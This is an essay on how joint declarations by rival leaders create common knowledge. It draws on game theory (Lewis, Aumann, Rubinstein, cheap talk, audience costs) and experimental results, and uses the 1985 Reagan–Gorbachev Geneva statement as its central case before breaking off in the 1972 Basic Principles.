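# Joint leader declarations and common knowledge, from Reagan and Gorbachev to Biden and Xi

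## What common knowledge is and why rivals may need it

On 21 November 1985, at the end of their first meeting, US President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev issued a joint statement in Geneva. Most of it dealt with arms talks, consulates, student exchanges and air safety. Under the heading "Security", the two sides agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1985).

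Rival governments have made several such declarations since. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated the sentence in January 2022. In 2023, governments including the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of AI, and in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These texts are not treaties and provide for no inspectors or penalties.

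Reagan had already said much the same thing as the 1985 sentence in his own speeches. Gorbachev wanted it in the text and, according to the National Security Archive (2005), stressed it repeatedly after he returned home. Neither man changed his mind in Geneva about nuclear war. If both already believed the sentence, what did saying it together add? Philosophers and economists have studied an abstract version of this puzzle since the 1960s. Their answer depends on the difference between a fact that everyone knows and a fact that is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

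### Knowing, and knowing that others know

A group has shared knowledge of a fact when every member knows it, even if the members don't know that the others know it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at a class already knowing that the teacher will be late, but each may suppose that nobody else has heard. A belief like this about what someone else believes, including what they believe about one's own beliefs, is called a higher-order belief. When one student then mentions aloud that the teacher is running late, the fact becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

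The difference changes what people do, even if it can look pedantic. A puzzle that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published in 1953 illustrates this, and the Encyclopedia's variation is set at a barbecue. Two diners, Ann and Bob, have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see their own face, but Ann and Bob can see each other's, so everyone at the table knows that at least one diner is messy. The cook then announces that at least one diner is messy, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring, but Ann and Bob both reach for a napkin at the second.

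Before the announcement, Ann had to allow that her own face might be clean. In that case Bob would see only clean faces and would not know that anyone was messy. After the announcement, if Bob saw only clean faces, he would realise that the cook meant him and would wipe his face at the first ring. When he sits still, Ann can infer that he sees a messy face, which must be hers. Bob reasons the same way about her. With three messy diners, everyone already knows that everyone knows that somebody is messy. The cook's remark still makes a difference because it adds the missing third level, at which everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it.

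So a statement can change its listeners' behaviour without giving them new information about its subject. Whether this happened in 1985 depends on how sure each leader already was about the other, which is a question of history rather than logic. But the puzzle does show that a sentence wasn't necessarily empty just because both men believed it.

### One public event, every level at once

The philosopher David Lewis, who introduced the term common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), defined it so that people don't have to hold an endless series of "he knows that she knows" in mind, which seems more than anyone could do. *Reasoning with reasons* (Vromen 2023) sets out the definition in full. It requires a single state of affairs, which Lewis calls a basis, that meets three conditions.

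The ceremony in Geneva is an example. The two leaders spoke side by side, and according to the Reagan Library's transcript, Gorbachev began by telling the audience that it already had the joint statement. First, everyone present had reason to believe that the ceremony was taking place. Second, the ceremony gave each of them reason to believe that all the others had reason to believe this too. Third, it gave each of them reason to believe that the two governments had issued this sentence.

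Lewis must also assume that the people involved share background information and standards of inference, and have reason to think that they do. Reagan has reason to believe that the governments issued the sentence. He also has reason to believe that Gorbachev is aware of the ceremony, and since Gorbachev draws the same conclusions from it as he does, Reagan has reason to believe that Gorbachev has reason to believe that the governments issued the sentence. Gorbachev can see that Reagan can reason this way, which gives the third level, and the same event and assumption give all the rest. Nobody has to work through these levels, as long as the reasons for each one are available to them.

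Lewis's argument relies heavily on the assumption about shared standards. Vromen points out that Lewis never proved the step that depends on this assumption, and that later writers have had to add that step as an axiom or derive it from other axioms. The assumption is harmless among friends at a dinner table, but it is the part most likely to fail between two governments with separate histories, languages and intelligence services, since the same public words may lead them to different conclusions.

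Lewis also defined common knowledge in terms of reasons to believe rather than knowledge. In a 1978 footnote, which Vromen quotes, he called the name he had chosen "unfortunate" because what a group has common reason to believe may not be knowledge and may even be false. So a public event can make a false claim common knowledge in Lewis's sense.

The economist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge differently in 1976. He described what a person knows by grouping together all the situations that person cannot tell apart. A chain of situations starts with the actual one, and each step leads to a situation that at least one of the people involved cannot distinguish from the one before. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it is true in every situation that such a chain can reach.

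Aumann used the definition to prove a theorem about two people who start with the same prior probabilities and correctly revise them in light of what each learns. If their current estimates of an event are common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal, so the two cannot, in his phrase, "agree to disagree." Rivals constantly do, and the Geneva statement records that serious differences remained. If two rivals openly disagree about, say, the odds of a surprise attack, the theorem implies that they started with different prior probabilities, did not both revise them correctly, or lack common knowledge of each other's real estimates.

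### A game of restraint

Common knowledge is useful to rival governments only if they share some interests, as the two sides in most conflicts do. The Nobel Prize committee's 2005 background paper on the economist Thomas Schelling credits *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with drawing attention away from games like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and towards the mixture of conflicting and common interests in almost every real dispute. An arms race can have that mixture. Two governments, North and South, each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers show how well each outcome suits each government, with North's number first.

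| | South restrains | South races |
|---|---|---|
| North restrains | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| North races | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both like mutual restraint best. Both do tolerably by racing, whatever the other does. The disaster is to hold back alone.

Let *p* be North's estimate of the probability that South will restrain. Restraint earns North 9 if South restrains and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 9*p*. Racing earns North 8 if South restrains and 7 if South races, so its expected value is 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than 7/8. Compared with racing, restraint gains North one point if South restrains (9 against 8) and loses it seven if South races (0 against 7), so North needs odds of better than seven to one that South will restrain. A North that is 80 per cent confident in South will race, because restraint is worth 7.2 to it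 and racing 7.8.

South faces the same numbers. It will restrain itself only if it is more than 7/8 sure that North will too, so what North should expect from South depends on what South expects from North, which depends in turn on what South thinks North expects. Schelling described the same regress in a couple who lose each other in a department store, where each must guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is making the same guess. The regress is characteristic of coordination games, in which each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Mutual restraint is stable if both sides expect it, and so is mutual racing. Two governments that privately think the race is pointless and would prefer to stop may therefore keep racing for decades, each acting reasonably given its doubts about the other.

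If a government that races alone earns 10 instead of 8, restraint is still worth 9*p*, but racing is worth 10*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + 3*p*. The advantage of racing is therefore 7 − 6*p*. Even when *p* is 1 and the other side is certain to restrain, racing is worth one point more, and any doubt increases its advantage. Both sides race and get 7, though both would rather have 9. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Even if the governments have common knowledge of each other's payoffs and intentions, racing is still the better choice for each. Only something that alters the payoffs will help, such as a penalty for cheating or a future in which the other side can retaliate.

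Much therefore depends on whether the number is 8 or 10, and the 1985 sentence can be read as a claim about that number. A government that thinks it could win a nuclear war has more to gain from a lead in weapons than one that thinks nobody could. This reading fits only loosely, because a lead can be useful even without a war. But it suggests that the sentence might have been meant to prevent an arms race driven by mutual suspicion. If each leader privately saw an 8 but suspected that the other saw a 10, both would race, and each would take the other's racing as confirmation of that suspicion.

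### Why private messages may not be enough

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein used what he called the electronic mail game to show that, under strict assumptions, North and South could never settle this privately by having North send a confidential message and South acknowledge it.

In the Encyclopedia's version, two friends try to meet at the right branch of a restaurant, but the same argument applies to the restraint game. Suppose both governments have the same payoff for racing alone, which is 10 with probability 0.51 and 8 with probability 0.49. North finds out which it is, and South does not. If it is 8, and only then, North's computer sends South a message. South's computer automatically confirms receipt, North's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, say one in a hundred, so sooner or later one is lost and the exchange stops.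 Each government can see only how many messages its own computer has sent.

The argument goes up one message at a time, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

1. North's computer has sent nothing. The payoff must be 10, and North races.
2. South's computer has sent nothing, because nothing has arrived. Either the payoff is 10 (probability 0.51), or it is 8 and the first message got lost (0.49 × 0.01, or 0.0049). South is about 99 per cent sure that it is the former. In that case North is racing, so South races.
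3. North's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message got lost (0.01), or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely. In that case South has sent nothing and, by step 2, is racing. North therefore cannot give South's restraint a probability of even one half. It needs 7/8, so it races.
4. South's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. Either the confirmation got lost, or North's answer to it did, and again the first is slightly more likely. In that case North is at step 3, and racing. South races.

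The reasoning in steps 3 and 4 applies to every higher number of messages. Even if each computer has sent seventeen, so that both governments know the payoff is 8, know that the other knows, and know many further things about each other's knowledge, they still race just as they would if no message had been sent. A more reliable line does not help. Even if only one message in a million is lost, a government whose last message went unanswered still thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other side is one step behind. In Aumann's terms, a chain of situations connects any number of messages to a payoff of 10, and at each link one side or the other cannot tell the two situations apart.

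The two friends in the restaurant story can solve their problem by talking face to face or by telephone, which makes the facts and their plans common knowledge at once. This is perhaps the purest theoretical case for a public ceremony over an exchange of confidential notes. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, showed that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly in smaller groups but never all together.

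The Encyclopedia describes a model by Michael Chwe that shows how such groups can fail to coordinate even when every message arrives. Four people stand at the corners of a square. Each is willing to join a revolt if at least three take part, and each talks only to the two neighbours. Everyone therefore knows of three willing people, counting themselves, which is enough for a revolt, but nobody revolts. No one knows whether the person diagonally opposite is willing, and everyone knows that each neighbour has the same doubt about the other neighbour, so no one can count on anyone else to act. If three of them all talked to one another instead, those three would revolt. Governments that rely on private assurances between pairs may have the same problem.

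### How near-certainty can do the job

Rubinstein himself found his result counterintuitive. Two people who had each seen seventeen confirmations would surely go ahead, and most would do so after two. Several later writers have tried to explain why. Binmore and Samuelson (2001) pointed out that sending and reading messages takes effort, so sensible people keep the exchange short. The philosopher Harvey Lederman traced the problem to the assumption that both players are perfectly rational and that their rationality is common knowledge. If one player thinks the other is likely enough to cooperate against its own calculated interest, a few messages can suffice.

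The reply that matters most for diplomacy came in the same year as the game. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, kept the infinite levels of belief about others' beliefs but required only a high probability at each level instead of certainty. Kajii and Morris (1997) give a short definition in *Common p-Belief*: an event is common *p*-belief when everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on at every further level.

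This kind of almost common knowledge is far more useful than the kind in the electronic mail game. In that game, the governments were completely certain for a great many levels and then abruptly lost that certainty. Here they have a little doubt at every level, with no sudden drop.

Suppose the same two governments stop using confirmations. When the payoff is 8, North's computer sends a single message, which gets lost one time in a hundred. North plans to restrain whenever it has sent the message, and South plans to restrain whenever it has received it. If South receives the message, it knows that the payoff is 8 and that North is restraining, so restraint earns it 9 instead of 8. If South doesn't receive the message, it is nearly sure that the payoff is 10, and it races. When North has sent the message, it is 99 per cent sure that South has it, so restraint is worth 8.91 to North and racing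 7.99. Neither side has reason to depart from the plan. The same holds for any line that loses fewer than one message in eight, because North's confidence that South has the message is then above the 7/8 threshold.

Here, less communication produces more cooperation. In Rubinstein's version, when North hears nothing back from South, South probably didn't get the message. If no confirmations are expected, North learns nothing from silence and remains 99 per cent confident that the message arrived. A public event is therefore less essential than the electronic mail game suggested. To restrain themselves, rivals need only common *p*-belief, with *p* above the threshold set by their payoffs, rather than perfect common knowledge. A private channel of the right design could in principle provide it. Even then, both governments will be right to race if each expects the other to ignore the message.

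People may be unable to have strict common knowledge, even when they are looking at the same object. In Lederman's example, two game show contestants, Alice and Bob, see a toy sailboat with a 100-centimetre mast, then another with a 300-centimetre mast. It is plainly public between them that the second mast is taller. But eyesight is inexact, so if the second mast looks 300 centimetres tall to Alice, she has to allow that it might look 299 to Bob. If it looked 299 to Bob, he would have to allow that it might look 298 to Alice. After two hundred such steps, the chain reaches a mast no taller than the first, so by Aumann's test the contestants lack common knowledge that the second is taller. Lederman concluded that people never have common knowledge.

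Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept the chain but deny that it matters much. On their account, the tall mast is public because both contestants have reasons to believe in it, and reasons to believe that the other does, as Lewis described. Someone can have a reason to believe something without having ruled out the opposite. This seems a sensible standard for diplomatic texts as well. Two governments never read a negotiated sentence in exactly the same way, and if slight differences of reading kept a sentence from being public, no communiqué could be public.

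### What a declaration puts in the open

All these results concern some fact becoming common knowledge, or nearly so. With a declaration, it is easy to confuse at least four such facts: that the leaders spoke the words, that they believe them, that what they said is true, and that they will act on it.

A joint declaration automatically creates common knowledge only that both sides endorsed it. A ceremony with cameras and printed copies meets Lewis's conditions for common knowledge about as well as anything can. After 21 November 1985, no official in Washington or Moscow could pretend not to know that the other side had endorsed the joint statement.

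It is harder to make a belief common knowledge, because listeners have to assume that the speaker is sincere. The Encyclopedia describes a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's gown and says that it was his fault. Both of them already knew that, but his apology makes it openly known that he knows it too, because the guest assumes he is being honest. A waiter has little to gain by falsely taking the blame, while a head of government may have a lot to gain by falsely professing a horror of war. A sceptical general on either side could hear the 1985 sentence, doubt that the other leader meant it, and suspect that his counterparts doubted it just as much.

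Whether anyone can win a nuclear war depends on warheads, defences and what counts as winning. Two leaders can sincerely and publicly agree on the answer and both be wrong. Lewis's 1978 footnote applies here.

In the restraint game, North restrains when it is more than 7/8 sure that South will restrain, so South's opinions about nuclear war matter only as far as they bear on what South will do. Two lines further on, the Geneva statement did include a sentence about conduct: "They will not seek to achieve military superiority." But each side wants the other to restrain regardless of its own plans, because the other's restraint raises its payoff from 0 to 9 if it restrains and from 7 to 8 if it races. A government that plans to race therefore has as much reason to sign as one that does not. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had pairs of students in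 Manchester announce their intentions before playing a game with this feature. When both players had announced the cooperative choice, they went on to make it less than half the time.

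## What publishing agreed words adds to a private understanding

Reagan and Gorbachev created common knowledge between themselves by talking face to face, even through interpreters, so they did not need a printed statement for that.

If publishing the sentence added anything, it must have done so through people who were not in the room and what each leader expected them to do.

### People outside the room

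The restraint game treats each government as a single player, but a leader needs budget officials, weapons laboratories and military planners to carry out a decision to restrain, and the other side has to guess whether they will. Suppose North is 95 per cent sure that South's leader means to restrain, and 90 per cent sure that his officials and armed forces will follow him if he does. North's confidence that South will restrain is then 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855. North needs 7/8 (0.875), so it races even though it trusts South's leader. If a published statement raised the second figure from 90 to 95 per cent, the product would be about 0.90 and North would restrain.

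South's leader could instead inform his officials by secret order, but North would not see it. When he publishes a statement, his planners learn what he has endorsed, and North can see that they know. Officials who favour restraint can also quote the statement to colleagues, who can't dismiss it as a rumour. Still, nobody has to obey such a statement, and a planner may reasonably think that a general sentence about nuclear war has no bearing on his own missile programme.

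Leaders also leave office. A private understanding then survives only in memories and notes, which the two sides may have written differently and a new leader may never read. If South's leader reminds North's new president of what her predecessor promised, she has little way of knowing whether he is exaggerating. With a published text, both have the same words. She can still abandon the text, but other governments will probably notice if she contradicts it. She can also reaffirm it, which would mean little if nobody else had heard of it.

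When two rival leaders talk alone, their allies may suspect a bargain at their expense, and a published text tells them at least part of what the two agreed. Other states may also be parties to the understanding. The five nuclear-weapon states could exchange private assurances in all ten possible pairs, and each could still doubt what the other four had told one another. Michael Chwe's four would-be rebels had the same problem and failed to act because each talked only to two neighbours. If there is a single public text, all five states can read it, and each knows that the others can.

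A domestic public can choose to punish a leader who breaks a public promise. Publication may also affect people who already agree with the sentence. The psychologist Steven Pinker, talking to Yascha Mounk about his book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* (2025), used the story of the emperor's new clothes, in which the crowd mocks the emperor only after a child says aloud what everyone can see. Similarly, officials or citizens who privately think a nuclear war is unwinnable, but believe they are in a minority, may speak more freely once their own leader and the enemy's leader have said so together.

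### Why the exact words matter

Schelling asked how two people would find each other in New York if they had agreed to meet but forgotten to say where. The most common answer was Grand Central Station. It had no special merit as a meeting place, but each person could expect the other to think of it. An option that stands out like this is a focal point. A sentence that two governments have published can also become a focal point. When officials on each side later have to guess what the other regards as settled, both can think of the same words.

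Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, thought that economists made too much of focal points. People who need to coordinate can usually talk, and by talking they can choose something better than whatever stands out. In their example, two colleagues who want to eat together might each go to the diner at the railway station because it is the obvious place, although the town has three better restaurants. If they talked in the car park first, they could agree on one of those instead.

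Governments can choose words by talking, and those words can then serve as a focal point when talking is difficult, as it often is in a crisis. An experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio suggests that public words can help people coordinate even when nobody has promised anything. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) reports that the players could not communicate, but the experimenters publicly suggested one of three equally good outcomes. Players coordinated 98 per cent of the time with the suggestion and 40 per cent without it. The rate was only 17 to 25 per cent when the experimenters suggested an outcome that was worse than the others, and 16 per cent when they suggested an unfair one. So publicity didn't make players follow a suggestion they had reason to dislike.

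Fixed wording also gives outsiders something to compare with later conduct. Officials who pass on a private understanding paraphrase it, and each paraphrase may shift the meaning a little. If a government drops a phrase from a published sentence, or replaces "must" with "should", foreign ministries can see the change and ask about it. But outsiders can check only conduct that the words cover. The 1985 sentence sets no limit on the number of missiles. The promise in the Geneva statement not to seek military superiority comes closer to a limit, but two governments can disagree for years about which of them is ahead.

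### Words that cost nothing

All these effects depend on people treating the published words as evidence of what a government thinks or will do. The main objection is that people have no reason to do so, because declarations are what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice and bind nobody.

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. If their interests are directly opposed, the message conveys nothing, because the receiver would only lose by responding to it. The message can convey everything the sender knows if their interests are identical, but only rough information if their interests partly align.

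A small example shows why. Suppose a government's desire for peace lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the government always wants its rival to think the value is 0.1 higher than it is. Precise claims can't work, because the rival would subtract 0.1 from whatever it heard, the government would add another 0.1, and so on. But the two sides can communicate with only two words if governments below 0.3 call themselves "wary" and those above 0.3 call themselves "peaceful". A rival that hears "wary" estimates 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and one that hears "peaceful" estimates 0.65. A government at exactly 0.3 would like its rival to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. Every government above 0.3 does better with "peaceful", and every government below 0.3 does better with "wary", because exaggerating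 would raise the rival's estimate too far.

With a bias of 0.1, this language can have at most two words. If the bias reaches 0.25, no message conveys any information. This is one reason, besides the difficulty of drafting, why statements between rivals tend to be vague, since a vague statement can be informative when a precise one would not be believable.

In any such model, the receiver can also rationally ignore everything the sender says. The sender then has no reason to choose words carefully, which makes it reasonable to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin found this outcome absurd for people who share a language. They argued that real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

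Farrell and Rabin applied two tests to messages about the speaker's own future conduct, such as a promise of restraint. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the restraint game, North's promise to restrain is self-committing, because South will restrain if it believes the promise, and North then earns 9 by restraining and 8 by racing. But the promise is not self-signalling, because North also gains from being believed when it has decided to race, earning 8 rather than 7.

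Aumann made this objection in 1990, using exactly these payoffs. He concluded that an agreement on the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*). In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone earns 10, the promise fails both tests.

Joseph Farrell had already given a reply in 1988, when he argued that everything depended on whether a player chose its move before or after its message. If North has already decided to race, its promise is worthless, as Aumann argued. If North speaks first and decides later, it has to consider what South now expects. If North thinks South believed the promise, it should keep it, and since South can work this out, South has some reason to believe the promise. Farrell didn't regard this as proof, and called the matter "rather unclear" in this case.

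Governments don't fit neatly into either case. A leader who signs a declaration has usually inherited weapons programmes that will run for another decade, so many of the moves were made before the message. But the leader can still cancel, delay or expand those programmes, and will do so partly in response to the other side.

### What players do in experiments

Experiments can partly answer whether people believe such promises. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, had players choose between a safe option, worth 800 points whatever the partner did, and a cooperative one, worth 1,000 points if the partner also chose it and nothing otherwise. Some pairs could not communicate. In others, one player first announced an intended choice, or both did so at the same time. Without messages, no pair reached the cooperative outcome in the last 11 of the 22 rounds.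 One-way messages raised the cooperation rate to 53 per cent and two-way messages to 90 per cent. Crawford attributed the difference to reassurance, since each player needed to hear from the other.

But these players had little reason to lie. Someone who planned to take the safe 800 points earned the same whether or not the partner cooperated, so Aumann's objection barely applied. Pinker's view of such games has a similar limit. He told Mounk that talk is self-reinforcing when two hunters must both turn up to catch a stag, but in his version a hunter who goes after rabbits instead gains nothing by misleading the other. In the version Farrell and Rabin take from Aumann, a hunter who sends the other after the stag has all the rabbits to himself. Arms races look more like Aumann's version, because a government that is building weapons would much prefer its rival not to build them.

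Clark and colleagues tested this by changing the payoffs in their experiment with Manchester students. A player who chose the safe option earned 900 points if the partner cooperated and 700 if not. Players announced the cooperative choice 81 per cent of the time but made it only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without messages. When the researchers used the payoffs of Cooper and colleagues, players cooperated 77 per cent of the time.

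Charness ran a fuller test with 252 students in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, the experimenter paired players randomly and anonymously, and one player in each pair marked a slip of paper to show an intended choice. One set of payoffs was the restraint game's, multiplied by ten and paid in pesetas. In a second set, a player who cooperated alone earned 10 pesetas instead of nothing. To test Farrell's reply, Charness also had some senders commit to their choice before writing the message, and told the receivers about this order. The table shows how often both players cooperated.

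| Game | No messages | One-way message, then choice | Choice, then one-way message | Two-way messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, last 11 rounds | 0% | 53% | – | 90% |
| Charness, restraint game | 17% | 86% | – | – |
| Charness, small payoff for cooperating alone | 13% | 88% | 38% | – |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | – | 2% | – | – |

Aumann's logic doesn't describe how most of these students behaved when the promise came first. Farrell's distinction held up fairly well. When senders had already made their choice, two of the six groups cooperated nearly all the time, two soon stopped cooperating, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. These results did not differ significantly from those with no messages under Charness's most cautious statistical test. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders promised cooperation 79 per cent of the time, but both players cooperated in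 only 2 of 90 pairings. A promise therefore helped when keeping it was in the speaker's interest, and hardly at all otherwise.

The Manchester and Barcelona results are still hard to reconcile. When Charness used the Manchester payoffs with one-way written messages, 84 per cent of pairings reached the cooperative outcome. The difference may be due to the students, the use of paper instead of computers, or having one speaker instead of two. The last possibility matters for joint declarations, which have at least two speakers. But neither experiment closely resembles a declaration, which governments negotiate line by line. One experiment had a single speaker, and in the other, players announced their plans simultaneously, without knowing what the other was about to announce.

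While these experiments varied what players promised, *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) varied what players knew about each other's knowledge. Online participants played a butcher or a baker, who could each work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to make hot dogs together for a larger one, which paid only if both chose it. Some players learned privately that conditions were good. Others also learned that their partner knew this, or that their partner knew that they knew. The last group heard the news over a loudspeaker, which made it common knowledge.

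Kyle Thomas, the lead author, gave rough results in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015): about 15 per cent tried to cooperate with private knowledge, 50 per cent with shared knowledge and 85 per cent with common knowledge. Pinker, a co-author, gave similar figures of about 10 per cent, just under half and about 90 per cent in a 2016 lecture, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*. The experiment is the most direct evidence that publicity changes behaviour, since the news about hot dogs was the same in every group. But the loudspeaker announcement was of a market price, which nobody had a reason to misreport. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a public ceremony spreads knowledge of what the leaders said, but doesn't show whether anyone should believe them.

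People also seem to draw the right inference from public events without working through each level of belief about belief. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed 57 participants cartoons of two library guards who see a student spill coffee. They asked whether one guard would be justified in holding a belief about the other's beliefs that was 18 levels deep. When the guards had seen the spill in full view of each other, 89.5 per cent of participants said yes. When each had seen it while hidden from the other, 17.5 per cent still said yes, crediting the guards with far more knowledge of each other's beliefs than they had. If officials make the same mistake, a government may wrongly assume that the other side understands its private assurances well.

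It is unclear how far these results apply to governments. Charness's students earned about $10 each and never knew whom they were playing. Governments deal with the same rivals for decades and can benefit from a reputation for keeping promises, which should make their words more credible than a stranger's. But governments also employ people to look for deception. Charness suggested that sophisticated players might treat a promise the same way whether it came before or after the sender chose a move, and such players would presumably notice Aumann's point without prompting.

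Higher stakes also raise the confidence a government needs before it restrains. In Charness's restraint game, senders who promised to cooperate did so 79 times out of 89, or about 89 per cent of the time, barely above the 7/8 needed to make trusting them worthwhile. Now suppose that North's payoff from restraining alone were -100 instead of 0, because the consequence could be military defeat. North would then need to be more than 99 per cent sure that South would restrain too. A promise as reliable as those in Charness's game would be far from enough, although it might still persuade a government that was already nearly convinced.

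### The price of going back on public words

A statement is no longer cheap talk if someone will punish the speaker for going back on it. The political scientist James Fearon developed this idea in 1994 to explain how threats could be believable. In his model, two governments in a public crisis can escalate, attack or back down, and a leader who escalates and then backs down faces a penalty at home that grows as the crisis continues. This penalty is called an audience cost. Governments with little resolve will want to back down early, so those that keep escalating in public show that they are serious. Fearon argued that democracies could send such signals more easily because their leaders have more to fear from domestic audiences.

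The same reasoning can apply to a promise of restraint. Let *c* be the penalty North's leader suffers for signing a declaration and then racing. Restraint is still worth 9*p*, but racing is now worth 7 + *p* − *c*, so restraint is better when *p* is greater than (7 − *c*)/8. If *c* is 3, North needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that South will show restraint, rather than more than 87.5 per cent.

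An audience cost can also answer Aumann's objection. Suppose South will restrain itself only if North signs. A North that is determined to race earns 7 if it refuses to sign, and 8 − *c* if it signs and South believes it. If *c* is greater than 1, such a government does better by refusing. A signature then conveys information, because only governments that might keep the promise have reason to sign.

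All this depends on whether *c* is large enough. In 2007 Michael Tomz tested audience costs with survey experiments on Americans. Respondents read about a country that sent its army into a neighbouring one. In some versions the US president stayed out from the start, and in others he threatened to intervene but didn't. Respondents disapproved more of the president who had made an empty threat, and their disapproval grew with how far he had escalated before backing down. Tomz attributed this mainly to concern for the United States' reputation.

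Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard replied in 2011 that people find it easy to punish a hypothetical president. They looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders avoided making threats so clear that they would be hard to back out of. Domestic audiences cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched the leader's earlier statements, and they cared about national honour whether or not the leader had made an explicit threat. Authoritarian governments threatened by democracies did not seem to reason about audience costs as the theory requires.

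These objections probably apply with more force to declarations. Both sides of the debate studied threats. A public that wants more missiles is unlikely to punish its leader for building them, and the leader can also say that the other side broke the agreement first. Short of nuclear war, it is hard to think of anything that would plainly violate the 1985 sentence. With wording this general, *c* may be close to zero, and any effect of publication would have to come through officials, allies and successors.

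### When privacy works better

Publicity can also make agreement harder. In 2007 Shuhei Kurizaki pointed out that a government threatened in public has a domestic audience too. Everyone would see it give way, so it may prefer to fight. A private threat is less credible because the government making it can retreat without embarrassment. But the other side can also concede without embarrassment, so in Kurizaki's model a private threat can be as effective as a public one.

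The Cuban missile crisis shows that a private promise can hold. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey but could not say so publicly. The missiles were gone by the following spring. A public promise might have looked like a concession under pressure and upset American allies. But the bargain concerned one action that the Soviet Union could check within months, so it is weaker evidence that a private understanding can guide several governments for decades.

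Pinker's explanation of indirect speech helps show what privacy protects. A driver stopped for speeding can openly offer the police officer a bribe, which is disastrous if the officer is honest. Hinting that it might be best to settle things on the spot is safer, because a corrupt officer will understand and an honest one can't prove anything. Leaders who sound out a rival about arms limits face a similar risk. If the rival refuses a public offer, both publics learn of the refusal, and the leader who made the offer may look weak. Pinker also argued, in the interview with Mounk, that states sometimes fight wars largely over face, because a public humiliation affects who will defer to whom in later disputes.

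Officials usually draft in private, where they can easily make and withdraw offers, and publish only what they agree on. The risk comes after publication. If one side visibly violates a published promise, the violation also becomes common knowledge, and each government has reason to expect the other to race. If the promise had been private, the two leaders might have repaired the damage before anyone else knew of the breach.

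### Three ways to publish

Rival governments can publish an agreement in at least three forms, which don't create the same common knowledge. A joint text is a single document that all the governments issue in agreed words. Matching readouts are separate accounts, one by each government, that contain the same agreed sentence. A one-sided report is a claim of agreement that only one government has published.

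| Form | What becomes common knowledge | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Joint text | Both governments endorsed these words | What each thinks the words require |
| Matching readouts | Each government publicly reports agreement on this sentence | Everything on which the two accounts differ |
| One-sided report | One government claims that both agreed | Whether the other agreed, and to what |

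A joint text is usually the hardest to obtain, because the governments have to agree on every line. But it lets officials on both sides quote the same document, and neither government can easily deny having accepted it. If the text exists in two languages, the governments may still disagree over the translation of a word.

Matching readouts let rival governments agree on one sentence while describing the rest of the meeting as they like. One government can present the sentence as a breakthrough, while the other places it below a long list of complaints about sanctions. Anyone who compares the two accounts can confirm that both governments published the sentence. But many people will read only their own government's account, and may not know that the other side published the same words unless a journalist or official tells them. The agreement is therefore less public than it would be in a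 joint text, especially when the accounts appear days apart or in different languages.

When only one government reports an agreement, the leaders still know what they told each other, but outsiders have only that government's word for it. If North announces an agreement and South keeps quiet, South may consent, or it may disagree but want to avoid a public quarrel. Silence can be useful because it lets South's leader go along with something his own hardliners would oppose. But South's planners then have no statement from their own leader to follow, and North can't be sure that anyone in South outside the meeting has heard of the agreement.

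## How the 1985 sentence was written and what followed

By the time Reagan and Gorbachev met, the United States and the Soviet Union had already issued two joint texts about avoiding nuclear war, but neither text had much credibility left.

### The promises of the 1970s

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev adopted the Basic Principles of Relations in Moscow on 29 May 1972. Their governments promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations and prevent nuclear war, and agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with those aims. They also publicized the text by having their ambassadors to the United Nations, including the future president George Bush, ask the Security Council to circulate it. It became a Council document, the United Nations' *Basic Principles of Relations Between the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*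 (1972).

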